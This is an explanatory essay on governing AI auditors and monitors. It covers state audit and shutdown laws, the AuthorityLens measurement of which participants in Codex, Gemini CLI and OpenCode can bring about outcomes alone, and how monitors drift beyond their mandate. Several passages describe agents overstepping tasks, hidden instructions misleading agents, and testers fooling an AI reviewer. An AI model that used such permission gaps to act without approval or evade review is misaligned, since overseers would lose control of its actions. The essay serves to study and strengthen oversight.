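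A ban on payment by result still allows less direct forms of support. METR was not paid for its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, but it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California Senate's website. The credits paid for the use of a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

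Illinois's SB 315 goes further on one point by requiring independent audits every year from 2028, so a developer can't avoid an awkward finding by not commissioning an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but it doesn't require independent audits. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

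### A shutdown power for California

Days after signing the two auditing laws, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four outside experts to recommend stronger measures. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. They propose that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

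CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. The experts also suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

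There is good experimental evidence for assigning auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked by other inspectors. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory falsely as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment alone contributed. Measuring factory pollution is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developers.

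The proposed laws would divide the work as follows, beside those already passed in California and New York.

| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who receives the findings | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer; the state learns only about methods and funding | The state can remove the auditor; no new penalty for the developer |
| AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state can strike off the auditor and refer it to the attorney general |
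| RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | The Department of Financial Services receives incident reports | The attorney general, through a court |
| California's November proposal | Perhaps the state chooses; developers pay | State regulators, without redactions | State officials can order a shutdown, subject to court review |

The shutdown power resembles a provisional hold. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift it when the danger passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

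Unlike the hold on the coding agent, the shutdown has no deadline for confirmation in the reported terms, so it would last until officials lifted it or the developer won in court. This seems the safer default when a model really is out of control, but a mistaken order could be ruinous. Requiring the state to seek a judge's confirmation within a few days would reduce that risk without delaying the shutdown.

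None of this will become law unless the legislature passes it. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to work with legislators on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this federal preference for self-regulation with the dozens of AI and privacy bills California passed in the same season.

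The accord provides for diagnosis by the auditor and some adjudication inside each company, but no binding enforcement. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but that person could not impose a legal penalty on a company that dismissed its auditor. An auditor's report could still matter if it became public or reached directors willing to act on it.

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of advanced models. In 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they joined a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November, partly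 over worries about AI and data centres. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, will be a member and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. A federal law could add to state laws or override them.

### Audits, a regulator or self-policing?

People who favour self-policing point out that developers usually know first and can act fastest. OpenAI could stop a training run on the day it found a problem, while the Commission, two months after its first requests, was still asking how many incidents there had been. Testing methods also change every few months, and a statute that required a particular method could force companies to keep using it after it became useless. But a company can abandon its own rule when the rule becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Self-policing also depends on competitors not gaining from another company's restraint.

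The case for independent audits with weak enforcement is that nobody yet knows which standards make a powerful model safe, so a regulator with strong powers could impose the wrong ones on everybody. Auditors can meanwhile gather evidence for courts, insurers, customers and legislators to use, and a mistaken audit does much less damage than a mistaken shutdown. This argument is strongest when auditors can publish their findings, and weak under SB 813, where the developer decides whether to have an audit and may be the only one to read the result.

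Supporters of a single strong regulator reply that evidence alone doesn't stop anyone. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could follow a safety rule only by delaying a product that earns €5 billion a year. A week's delay would cost it about €96 million in revenue. The largest fine under the AI Act would be €600 million, so a 16% chance of paying it would be enough to make the delay worthwhile. New York's $1 million for a first violation would not be enough even if the company were certain to pay. (Real fines seldom reach the maximum, and a delayed product may recover some of its sales later.)

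A regulator can also demand records that an auditor can only request, and the public knows whom to blame if the regulator fails. A proposed California ballot initiative would have created such a regulator, an AI Safety Commission with authority over the largest developers (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

A strong regulator has the same drawback that Michigan's claimants faced, but at a larger scale. If one body writes the standard, investigates the breach and orders the shutdown, a mistake at the start can pass through every stage. The regulator may also be too close to the companies, or to politicians who want those companies to win a race against other countries.

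California's November proposal tries to combine private auditors with a strong regulator, and comes closest to assigning each function to a different body. Auditors would diagnose, officials would order the shutdown, and a court would review the order. But the state would also license the auditors whose findings it reads, and might choose their assignments. Auditors who no longer have to please developers could then have a reason to please officials, either by finding danger where a governor has already announced it or by overlooking problems in a model that the state itself uses.

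## How can one measure how much authority a monitor holds?

A statute can limit auditors to reporting and require a court to review officials' orders, but an automated monitor's powers depend on what its software permits, which may go beyond its stated role. Chen and colleagues designed AuthorityLens, published in September 2026, to measure what each participant in an AI system can bring about, alone or with others. They applied it to three coding agents and found that the AI reviewer in one could do considerably more than review.

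### From outcomes to scores

The method starts with a declared list of outcomes. An outcome is a result, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder, rather than a particular command. For each outcome, an analyst identifies every *minimal group*, a set of participants who can bring it about together, but not if any one of them drops out. Participants can be people or AI models. Programs that apply fixed rules count as part of the system's settings, so a monitor with fixed thresholds, like the Oracle in the Cournot market, would get no score of its own.

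Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with three banks and a single outcome, compensation reaching a client's account. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody can compensate the client. In bank B, the handler can pay the client directly. In bank C, the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so the payment needs both.

| | Minimal group | System authority | Authority separation | Handler's score | Reviewer's score |
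|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No reviewer |
| Bank B | Handler | 1 | 1 | 1 | No reviewer |
| Bank C | Handler and reviewer | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

*System authority* ($v$) is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all. *Authority separation* ($\bar{m}$) is the average number of participants that those outcomes require. If $X$ is the whole list, $X_C$ is the achievable part of it, and $m(x)$ is the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome $x$, then

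$$v = \frac{|X_C|}{|X|} \qquad\qquad \bar{m} = \frac{1}{|X_C|}\sum_{x \in X_C} m(x)$$

Each participant also has a score, which the paper calls *principal authority*. A participant earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and nothing if it belongs to no minimal group. The score is the average over the whole list. With $d(p,x)$ as the size of the smallest minimal group that includes participant $p$,

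$$a(p) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{d(p,x)}$$

The calculation uses each participant's easiest route, because a safeguard on one route achieves little while an easier one is available. If the handler in bank C could also pay clients through an older system that didn't require approval, the handler's score would return to 1 and the reviewer's would fall to 0.

A participant can have a positive score without being indispensable. If a manager could make a payment alone and two clerks could make one only together, the manager would score 1 and each clerk 1/2, even though the manager could pay without either clerk.

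The same method applies to the company with the copied table, with "the agent loses access to the customer table" as the only outcome. In the first version of the story, the monitor could cause this alone, so it scores 1. In the second version, the access administrator scores 1 and the data protection reviewer scores 0, because only a company rule stops the administrator from acting without the reviewer. If the access system blocked any change without the reviewer's signature, each would score 1/2.

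The monitor in the second version scores 0 for this outcome, even if the reviewer accepts every finding it sends her. In that case, the monitor would have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the decision, but no formal authority. AuthorityLens measures whose participation the system requires, so it can't detect this kind of influence.

### Three coding agents

Chen and colleagues compiled a list of 599 outcomes, including reading private files, changing accounts and deploying software. They examined three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, in 13 configurations, each with its own permission and review settings. They read the source code of specific versions and tested operations in simulated environments with made-up data. An outcome counted only if the full result occurred. Replacing a credential, for example, meant activating the new one and retiring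 the old one.

When an outcome needed approval, the researchers gave it themselves, so the results show whose approval the software requires but not how often a reviewer would give it.

The table covers 10 of the 13 configurations. The "AI reviewer" is a model that checks some or all of the agent's actions before they take effect.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Average |
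|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, AI reviewer approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
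| Gemini CLI, Yolo with AI reviewer | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

The "full access" setting adds only two outcomes to those Codex can bring about, a password change and a change of user group. Its main effect is to let Codex bring about 279 others without a second participant. Codex can bring about 53% of the listed outcomes alone in the two approval modes and all of them with full access.

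Some settings restrict agents less than they appear to. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, yet the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, all without approval. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, by contrast, cut the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76. Chen and colleagues privately reported weaknesses in Codex and OpenCode to the tools' developers on 25 September, but note that the report does not mean the developers have confirmed them.

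### A reviewer that can also act

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it asks the user or a separate AI reviewer for approval. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the AI reviewer, calls using it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

The system-wide measures agree with this description. With either reviewer, Codex can bring about 597 outcomes, 279 of which need a second participant. But the two reviewers have different scores:

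$$a(\text{user}) = \frac{279/2}{599} = 0.233 \qquad\qquad a(\text{AI reviewer}) = \frac{134 + 279/2}{599} = 0.457$$

Both reviewers get half a point for each of the 279 outcomes that need approval. The AI reviewer also gets a full point for each of 134 outcomes it can bring about alone, because it can run its own commands.

| What the AI reviewer can do alone | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Read files and other information | 104 |
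| Read login records | 1 |
| Change the settings or state of a command session that is already open | 18 |
| Change the terminal, for example its text colour | 6 |
| Force a file's contents onto the disk | 1 |
| Remove a block of memory that programs share | 1 |
| Cancel unsaved changes to a database through a connection that is already open | 1 |
| Schedule a job, or run a program under a different root directory, if it starts with administrator rights | 2 |

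OpenAI's documentation says that the reviewer can make "read-only checks" to gather missing context, though it rarely does. Chen and colleagues found that "read-only" applies to the reviewer's ordinary access to files but not to everything else on the computer, so a read-only reviewer could cancel someone's database changes.

A reviewer needs some of these powers to do its job well. If it could not open a file, it would have to rely on the main agent's description of it. Reading accounts for 105 of the 134 outcomes, and a reviewer with only those 105 would still score 0.408. It is harder to see why a reviewer needs to change a terminal or schedule a job.

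Read access is itself a considerable power. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex's standard settings let commands read widely across the user's computer, because programming tools depend on files in many places. Commands may therefore be able to read sensitive files, such as those containing access keys.

The scores do not mean that the AI reviewer has twice the power of the person it replaces. Chen and colleagues count the user only when she gives an approval or types something that a program requires, although she can also read files on her own computer. The AI reviewer cannot carry out alone any of the 279 outcomes that need its approval, so it remains a second participant in those. It can carry out the other 134 alone, but so can the main agent. Replacing the person with a model therefore keeps the existing checks but gives a second piece of software 134 powers that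 it can use without anyone's approval.

### Another check or another holder

Adding an agent to a system separates authority if an outcome now requires that agent's participation, and replicates authority if the agent becomes a second participant who can bring about the outcome alone. For example, a company that wants two people to sign off on each payment can separate authority by adding a reviewer who must approve payments. Adding a second clerk who can make payments alone would replicate authority instead.

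Gemini CLI's optional AI reviewer provides separation. It is based on Conseca, a framework that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed for judging an agent's actions by their context, since deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its contents and what the user wants. In Yolo mode, where the agent rarely needs the user's approval, turning on the reviewer lowers the agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468. The reviewer scores 0.450 and can't bring about any of the outcomes alone.

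This score is almost the same as the Codex reviewer's 0.457, but almost half of that 0.457 comes from outcomes the reviewer can bring about alone. A monitor's authority therefore needs two figures, one for the part it holds alone and one for the part it shares, because it can misuse the first without anyone else's cooperation.

Assistants that an agent creates usually duplicate its authority. In Codex, each eligible assistant inherits the main agent's permissions and its score of 0.764, and the main agent's own score does not fall. In OpenCode, a helper called Explore is intended for looking through code, but like the main agent, it can bring about all 537 achievable outcomes alone. Adding ten such helpers would make authority look more divided on an organisation chart, but would give ten more participants the power to act alone.

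Requiring a second agent may add little if the two agents can approve each other's requests. Jing warns that formal separation then becomes self-approval.

The formula can also lower a participant's score when its veto is unchanged. In Gemini CLI's Default mode, 473 outcomes need the user's approval whether or not the AI reviewer is on. Turning the reviewer on raises the number of necessary participants from two to three, so the user's score falls from 0.395 to 0.263.

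### What the scores leave out

All 599 outcomes have equal weight, so changing the colour of text in a terminal counts as much as reading a secret file. Chen and colleagues say this is a convention for comparison and others can assign different weights. Removing the 24 most trivial outcomes, which concern command sessions and terminals, would still leave a gap between the two Codex reviewers, with the AI reviewer scoring 0.434 and the user 0.243.

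Any single scale can hide large differences in authority. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that a Microsoft scale gave the same level to two sets of permissions, although one reached 355 endpoints (points of access to a service) and the other reached 11. It recommends reporting several measures side by side and showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

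The scores also measure what could happen, not how often it does. About 47% of the outcomes Codex can achieve with a reviewer need approval, but those outcomes may be a small part of its daily work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Only 720 went to the AI reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.

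A reviewer that approved all 720 without reading them would have the same authority score, as would a person who accepts nearly every prompt, so diligence has to be measured separately. In OpenAI's own tests with artificial cases, the AI reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped its task and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and they caution against treating it as a guarantee of security.

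Counting reviewers does not establish that they are independent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where proposed code changes needed approval from an account other than the author's. Over one period, the lead's account approved 86 changes that people or their coding agents had proposed, and an AI agent submitted every approval. The records show two accounts for each change, but neither they nor any other source shows whether the lead had decided to accept it or the agent had decided for him.

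AuthorityLens also treats a system's settings as fixed, so its scores don't count the power to change them. A Codex user who approves actions scores 0.233, but she can remove the second participant from all 279 outcomes by switching to full access. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users do switch. Users also have some control over how the AI reviewer judges, because they can write their own policy for it within any limits their company sets.

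Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, use similar minimal groups but include the powers to update, override or disable a control. They also count participants under common control as one. Their main example is a security protocol from their own company, Havenlon. An action under this protocol normally needs five independently controlled parts of the system, but only three if someone can replace a certificate. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it analyses a model of the protocol rather than a deployed system.

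Wu and colleagues treat control over the record as another kind of authority. A score based only on who can remove a permission would leave out an administrator's power to delete the log entry afterwards.

The figures for the coding agents apply only to the versions that Chen and colleagues examined in August 2026, and the researchers may have missed a way to bring about an outcome in those versions. Finding one could raise system authority or lower the number of participants an outcome needs, but not the reverse. An individual score could rise or fall, because a new route might give a monitor another power or make its approval unnecessary.

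## What keeps a monitoring system within its mandate?

An authority score describes a monitor at the time it was measured. A monitor's mandate is what its owners have allowed it to watch and do, and for what purpose. The written mandate can stay the same for years while people give the monitor another permission, find a new use for its logs or stop questioning its alarms. This can happen without the software trying to expand its role, and each person involved may have a good reason for their part in it.

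In the company with the copied table, the monitor's mandate is to read the agent's commands and send findings to the data protection reviewer. Over a couple of years, the monitor could gain authority in at least six ways.

| Route to more authority | How it could happen in the company | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | An engineer gives the monitor an administrator account so that it can read more logs | Read-only access, and only to what the job needs |
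| Deference | The reviewer starts to confirm every finding scored above 80% | She sees the evidence, and judges some cases without the score |
| New uses of old data | Managers use the command logs to rank engineers | A written purpose and a deletion date |
| Control over its own rules | The monitor adjusts its own threshold after each batch of alarms | Someone else approves each change, and a log records every version |
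| Sole possession of the records | Only the monitor's owners can say what the agent did | A second party holds a copy |
| Temporary powers that persist | The monitor may revoke credentials during an attack, and keeps the power afterwards | The power expires unless someone renews it |

### A monitor that could crash the computer

The security company CrowdStrike sells a monitor called Falcon, which watches the programs on a computer and blocks those that seem to be part of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls everything else on the machine. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

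On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a small file of new detection instructions for its Falcon security software. The instructions referred to 21 inputs but the installed software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines were crashing and restarting repeatedly, and technicians often had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, and Channel Dive reports losses of more than $5 billion at Fortune 500 companies alone.

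Falcon's access allowed it to cause an outcome that nobody wanted a monitor to be able to cause, even though it had not wrongly flagged any program and no attacker had taken it over. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper already had a rule against this, the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires.

Microsoft now requires security companies to release updates to one group of computers after another while watching for problems, a rule it announced a few months after the crash. It has also built a way for security products to work outside the kernel, in "user mode", where ordinary applications run. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised a private test of this platform, and every security company has been able to use it since 17 November 2026, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones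 de equipos* (2026).

ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains how it works. Windows tells the security product about activity involving files, running programs, system settings and the internal handles that programs use to reach them. The product applies its own detection rules and, for some kinds of activity, can ask Windows to block what it has found. The security company thus still decides what counts as an attack, but Windows carries out the block. If the product crashes, the computer should keep running, although a bad rule can still block harmless programs.

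Microsoft still allows security software in the kernel, and CrowdStrike, which plans to support the platform in early 2027, says it will add to Falcon's kernel protections, not replace them. Security companies have good reasons to hesitate about leaving the kernel. Sophos' *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024) argues that kernel access lets a product prevent malicious activity instead of just observing it, and keep working after attackers have compromised parts of Windows. Jeff Tang, a consultant quoted by Channel Dive, pointed out that a monitor in user mode is on the same level as the malware, so the malware has an equal chance of shutting it down. He was speaking before the platform's release, and its built-in blocking partly addresses the concern about prevention, but tampering is a harder problem.

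The change also moves authority to Microsoft, which sells a competing security product, Defender. ilSoftware.it observes that detection will depend more on a central component of Windows and that other companies may lose some independence.

A company that monitors AI agents can often take the easier option of sending a copy of each command to a monitor on another machine. The agent has no account there, so the monitor needs no special powers on the agent's machine to protect itself. The copy has to include everything the monitor needs, and the monitor's read-only restriction has to cover more than files. For example, the Codex reviewer with read-only file access could still cancel someone's database changes.

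### Who may change its rules?

Many of CrowdStrike's customers had set their software to stay a version or two behind so that others would find the bugs first. The faulty file reached them anyway, because that setting applied only to new versions of the program, not to new detection instructions. CrowdStrike has since given customers control over the timing of both. If a company approves a monitor once and lets its rules change freely afterwards, the approval covers very little of what the monitor may later do.

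*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for the software that scores an AI system's actions for safety. People or programs in separate roles look for failures, verify them against the organisation's written norms, rank them and prepare corrections. Nobody edits the scoring rules directly. Corrections go out in signed, numbered batches, with test results showing that the update has not broken something else. Each batch goes to a few systems first, and operators can withdraw it. Each score includes the version number of the rules that produced it, so a reviewer can check months later which rules were in force.

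Their design also measures how often auditors have checked the scorer's judgement on a particular kind of case. In their example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to keep taking a medicine after a possible side effect. Even if the scorer rates the reply as safe, the system sends the draft to a clinician if auditors have examined few similar cases. The scorer therefore gains authority only as evidence about its judgement accumulates, which seems a sensible rule for monitors in general.

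The procedure still leaves open who approves a change. Malomgré and Simoens allow an AI agent to fill any of the roles, so a company could follow every step without a person or a rival team reading the change. They have shown that the software runs in two scenarios, but not yet that it makes a deployed system safer.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) focuses on changes that widen what a system may do. In its design, one layer proposes an action, another decides, a third issues a signed permission, and a checkpoint verifies the signature before the action is carried out. As long as the deciding layer receives genuine information, no other layer can extend the list of authorised acts by itself. The preprint is conceptual and reports no measurements.

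The argument against requiring prior approval is that attackers can act while a monitoring system waits for it. Some attackers install a driver (a program that operates hardware) that Microsoft has signed despite a known flaw, then use the flaw to disable a computer's security software from the kernel. Attackers learn of a flawed driver on the day it becomes public, while security companies may take a release cycle to respond. The security company Elastic therefore lets its system read three public lists of such drivers, write its own detection rules and deploy them at once, as Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026) describes. The process began with 65 rules in 2023, and the library now covers more than 800 drivers. Elastic publishes every rule with the source that prompted it, so outsiders can find mistakes, but only after the rule is live.

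This works partly because the job is narrow. Each rule matches one known file, and three outside lists determine which files qualify. A monitor that rewrote its own definition of "suspicious" every night would have far more discretion, and its critics would learn much less from what it published.

Gradual release is a less burdensome limit than full approval. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited perhaps an hour for the new protection. Similarly, an AI monitor could use a new rule to raise alarms immediately, but use it to hold an agent's actions only after somebody has looked at what the rule flags.

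### Reviewers who follow the score

A monitor can gain authority without any change to its software if the person who is supposed to judge its findings stops doing so. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system affected 27 radiologists assessing 50 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

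Showing reviewers the monitor's reasons can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Because an explanation presents the case for the monitor's conclusion, reviewers need to read the underlying evidence before the explanation.

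A company can also measure how much reviewers defer to the monitor by hiding its score in a random sample of cases. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of findings when they see the score and 60% of similar findings when they don't. Then a third of the confirmations made with the score visible are due to seeing it. This doesn't show which group is right, because the score may contain information that isn't in the evidence. To find out, a second reviewer with more time would have to examine some of the disputed cases.

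### Old data, new purposes

Function creep is a common complaint about databases. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of law and technology, argues that a new use of old data counts as function creep only if it changes the system's real purpose, and does so gradually enough that the people affected get no proper chance to object.

For example, in 2020 Singapore's government told the public that it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After an outcry, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime, which still allowed more than the government had promised people when they joined.

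AI developers face a similar decision about the conversations they monitor. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitor flagged messages in which an 18-year-old Canadian had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages and some wanted to alert the police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's leaders decided the messages did not meet the company's test of a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm. They banned the account and told nobody. In February 2026 a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, and police identified the user as the suspect.

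OpenAI then told the Canadian government that the user had opened a second account after the ban and that it had since changed its criteria. The new criteria leave more room to report people who don't mention a target, a method or a time, and OpenAI said it would have reported this account under them (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). British Columbia still sued OpenAI in September over its failure to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

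An alarm that once could get a user's account closed can now send the police to their home. OpenAI announced this change, and after eight deaths many people would call it overdue, so it isn't function creep in Koops's full sense. But the monitor's mistakes now have more serious consequences, and outsiders can't tell how common they are. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 200 referrals uncovered a real threat and how many sent officers to someone who was writing a novel. It would be just as useful to know how many cases reviewers considered but did not report.

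OpenAI also keeps adding uses for its monitoring. ChatGPT is to answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and OpenAI is working on applying the same caution to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. Each new use deserves its own decision and its own standard of evidence, because a probability that justifies a cautious answer is much too low to justify calling the police.

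European data protection law lets a company collect personal data only for a stated purpose. The company may not process the data in ways incompatible with that purpose or keep it in identifiable form longer than the purpose requires. Pierucci and colleagues would write comparable limits into the public rules for AI agents, which would state what may be observed and how the evidence is recorded and reviewed.

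Deletion is the stronger of the two, because nobody can put deleted data to a new use. But a court can override a deletion policy. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered it to preserve them, regardless of users' wishes, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order stayed in force until September.

### Who else holds the records?

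From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, to monitor the cash in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the person who ran the branch and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people over about 16 years, most of them in cases the Post Office brought itself.

Many of the shortfalls came from faults in Horizon. Branch managers found this very hard to prove, because Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and the Post Office controlled requests for them. The Post Office insisted for years that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely, but in 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could do so without the manager's knowledge. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

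If each manager had held a complete copy of the transactions, an accountant could have compared the two sets. For AI agents, the engineer who runs the agent or an outside company could hold a second copy of the monitor's logs. If the logs are too sensitive to share, the monitor's owner can send the other party a digital fingerprint of them every hour. The other party can use the fingerprint to detect later edits without seeing the contents, but can't use it to restore deleted entries. Neither method helps with events that the monitor never recorded.

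### Emergency powers that stay

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the FBI wider power to demand business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The power was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public learned of this only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the section was again about to expire, and let the section lapse in 2020.

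The expiry dates forced several votes, and the one in 2015 mattered because legislators finally knew what they were renewing. An AI monitor's temporary power should likewise lapse unless its owners can show how often they used it and what it achieved, to the satisfaction of someone who does not run the monitor.

Some powers can end when the problem that justified them is fixed. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) describes a new function in Microsoft's security software that protects computers with a known flaw until their owner installs the official fix. It can restrict network connections or permissions, and it removes the restrictions automatically once the fix is in place. Administrators must approve preventive restrictions, after a simulation based on 90 days of the company's real activity. During an attack, the software can impose restrictions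 without approval, and administrators can reverse them. If a company never installs the fix, its temporary restrictions have no other end date. Adding a fixed time limit would make somebody notice that the flaw is still there.

### What a reversal rate shows

An appeal lets the person affected challenge a monitor that has overstepped, and the outcomes of many appeals provide some evidence of how often monitors overstep. Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of those appealed. Social media companies reverse a far larger share. In February 2026, the European Commission reviewed the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act and counted about 165 million complaints to platforms about their moderation decisions. The platforms had reversed their decisions in about 30% of these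 cases.

The rate depends on who appeals, what they dispute and how carefully somebody reads the appeal, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's monitors are nine times as accurate. Many banned accounts belong to spammers or to people running thousands of accounts, who may appeal automatically or not at all. Most disputes on social media concern single posts, where the rules leave more room for argument.

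In an invented example, a company imposes 1,000 restrictions and 100 of them are wrong. When the notice is clear, 30% of the people wrongly restricted appeal, and so do 5% of those rightly restricted. Careful reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes that reach them and do not reverse any correct restrictions.

| | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear notice, careful reviewers | 75 | 24 | 32% |
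| Confusing notice, so only 10% of the wrongly restricted appeal | 55 | 8 | 15% |
| Clear notice, but reviewers correct only 20% of the mistakes | 75 | 6 | 8% |

The monitor makes the same 100 mistakes each time. A manager judged on the reversal rate could lower it by writing worse notices, so that fewer people contest the mistakes. MiDAS's reversal rate would also have been lower because some claimants never saw its questionnaires.

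An appeal is harder to dismiss without a proper review when someone outside the company hears it. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and a user who loses can go to a certified independent body, though its decision does not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That figure can't be the platforms' general error rate, because it covers only users who were confident enough in their case to take it outside the company. Some reversals are also weak evidence about the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, ruled against platforms in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but many of those were default rulings because the platform had failed to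 send it the disputed content.

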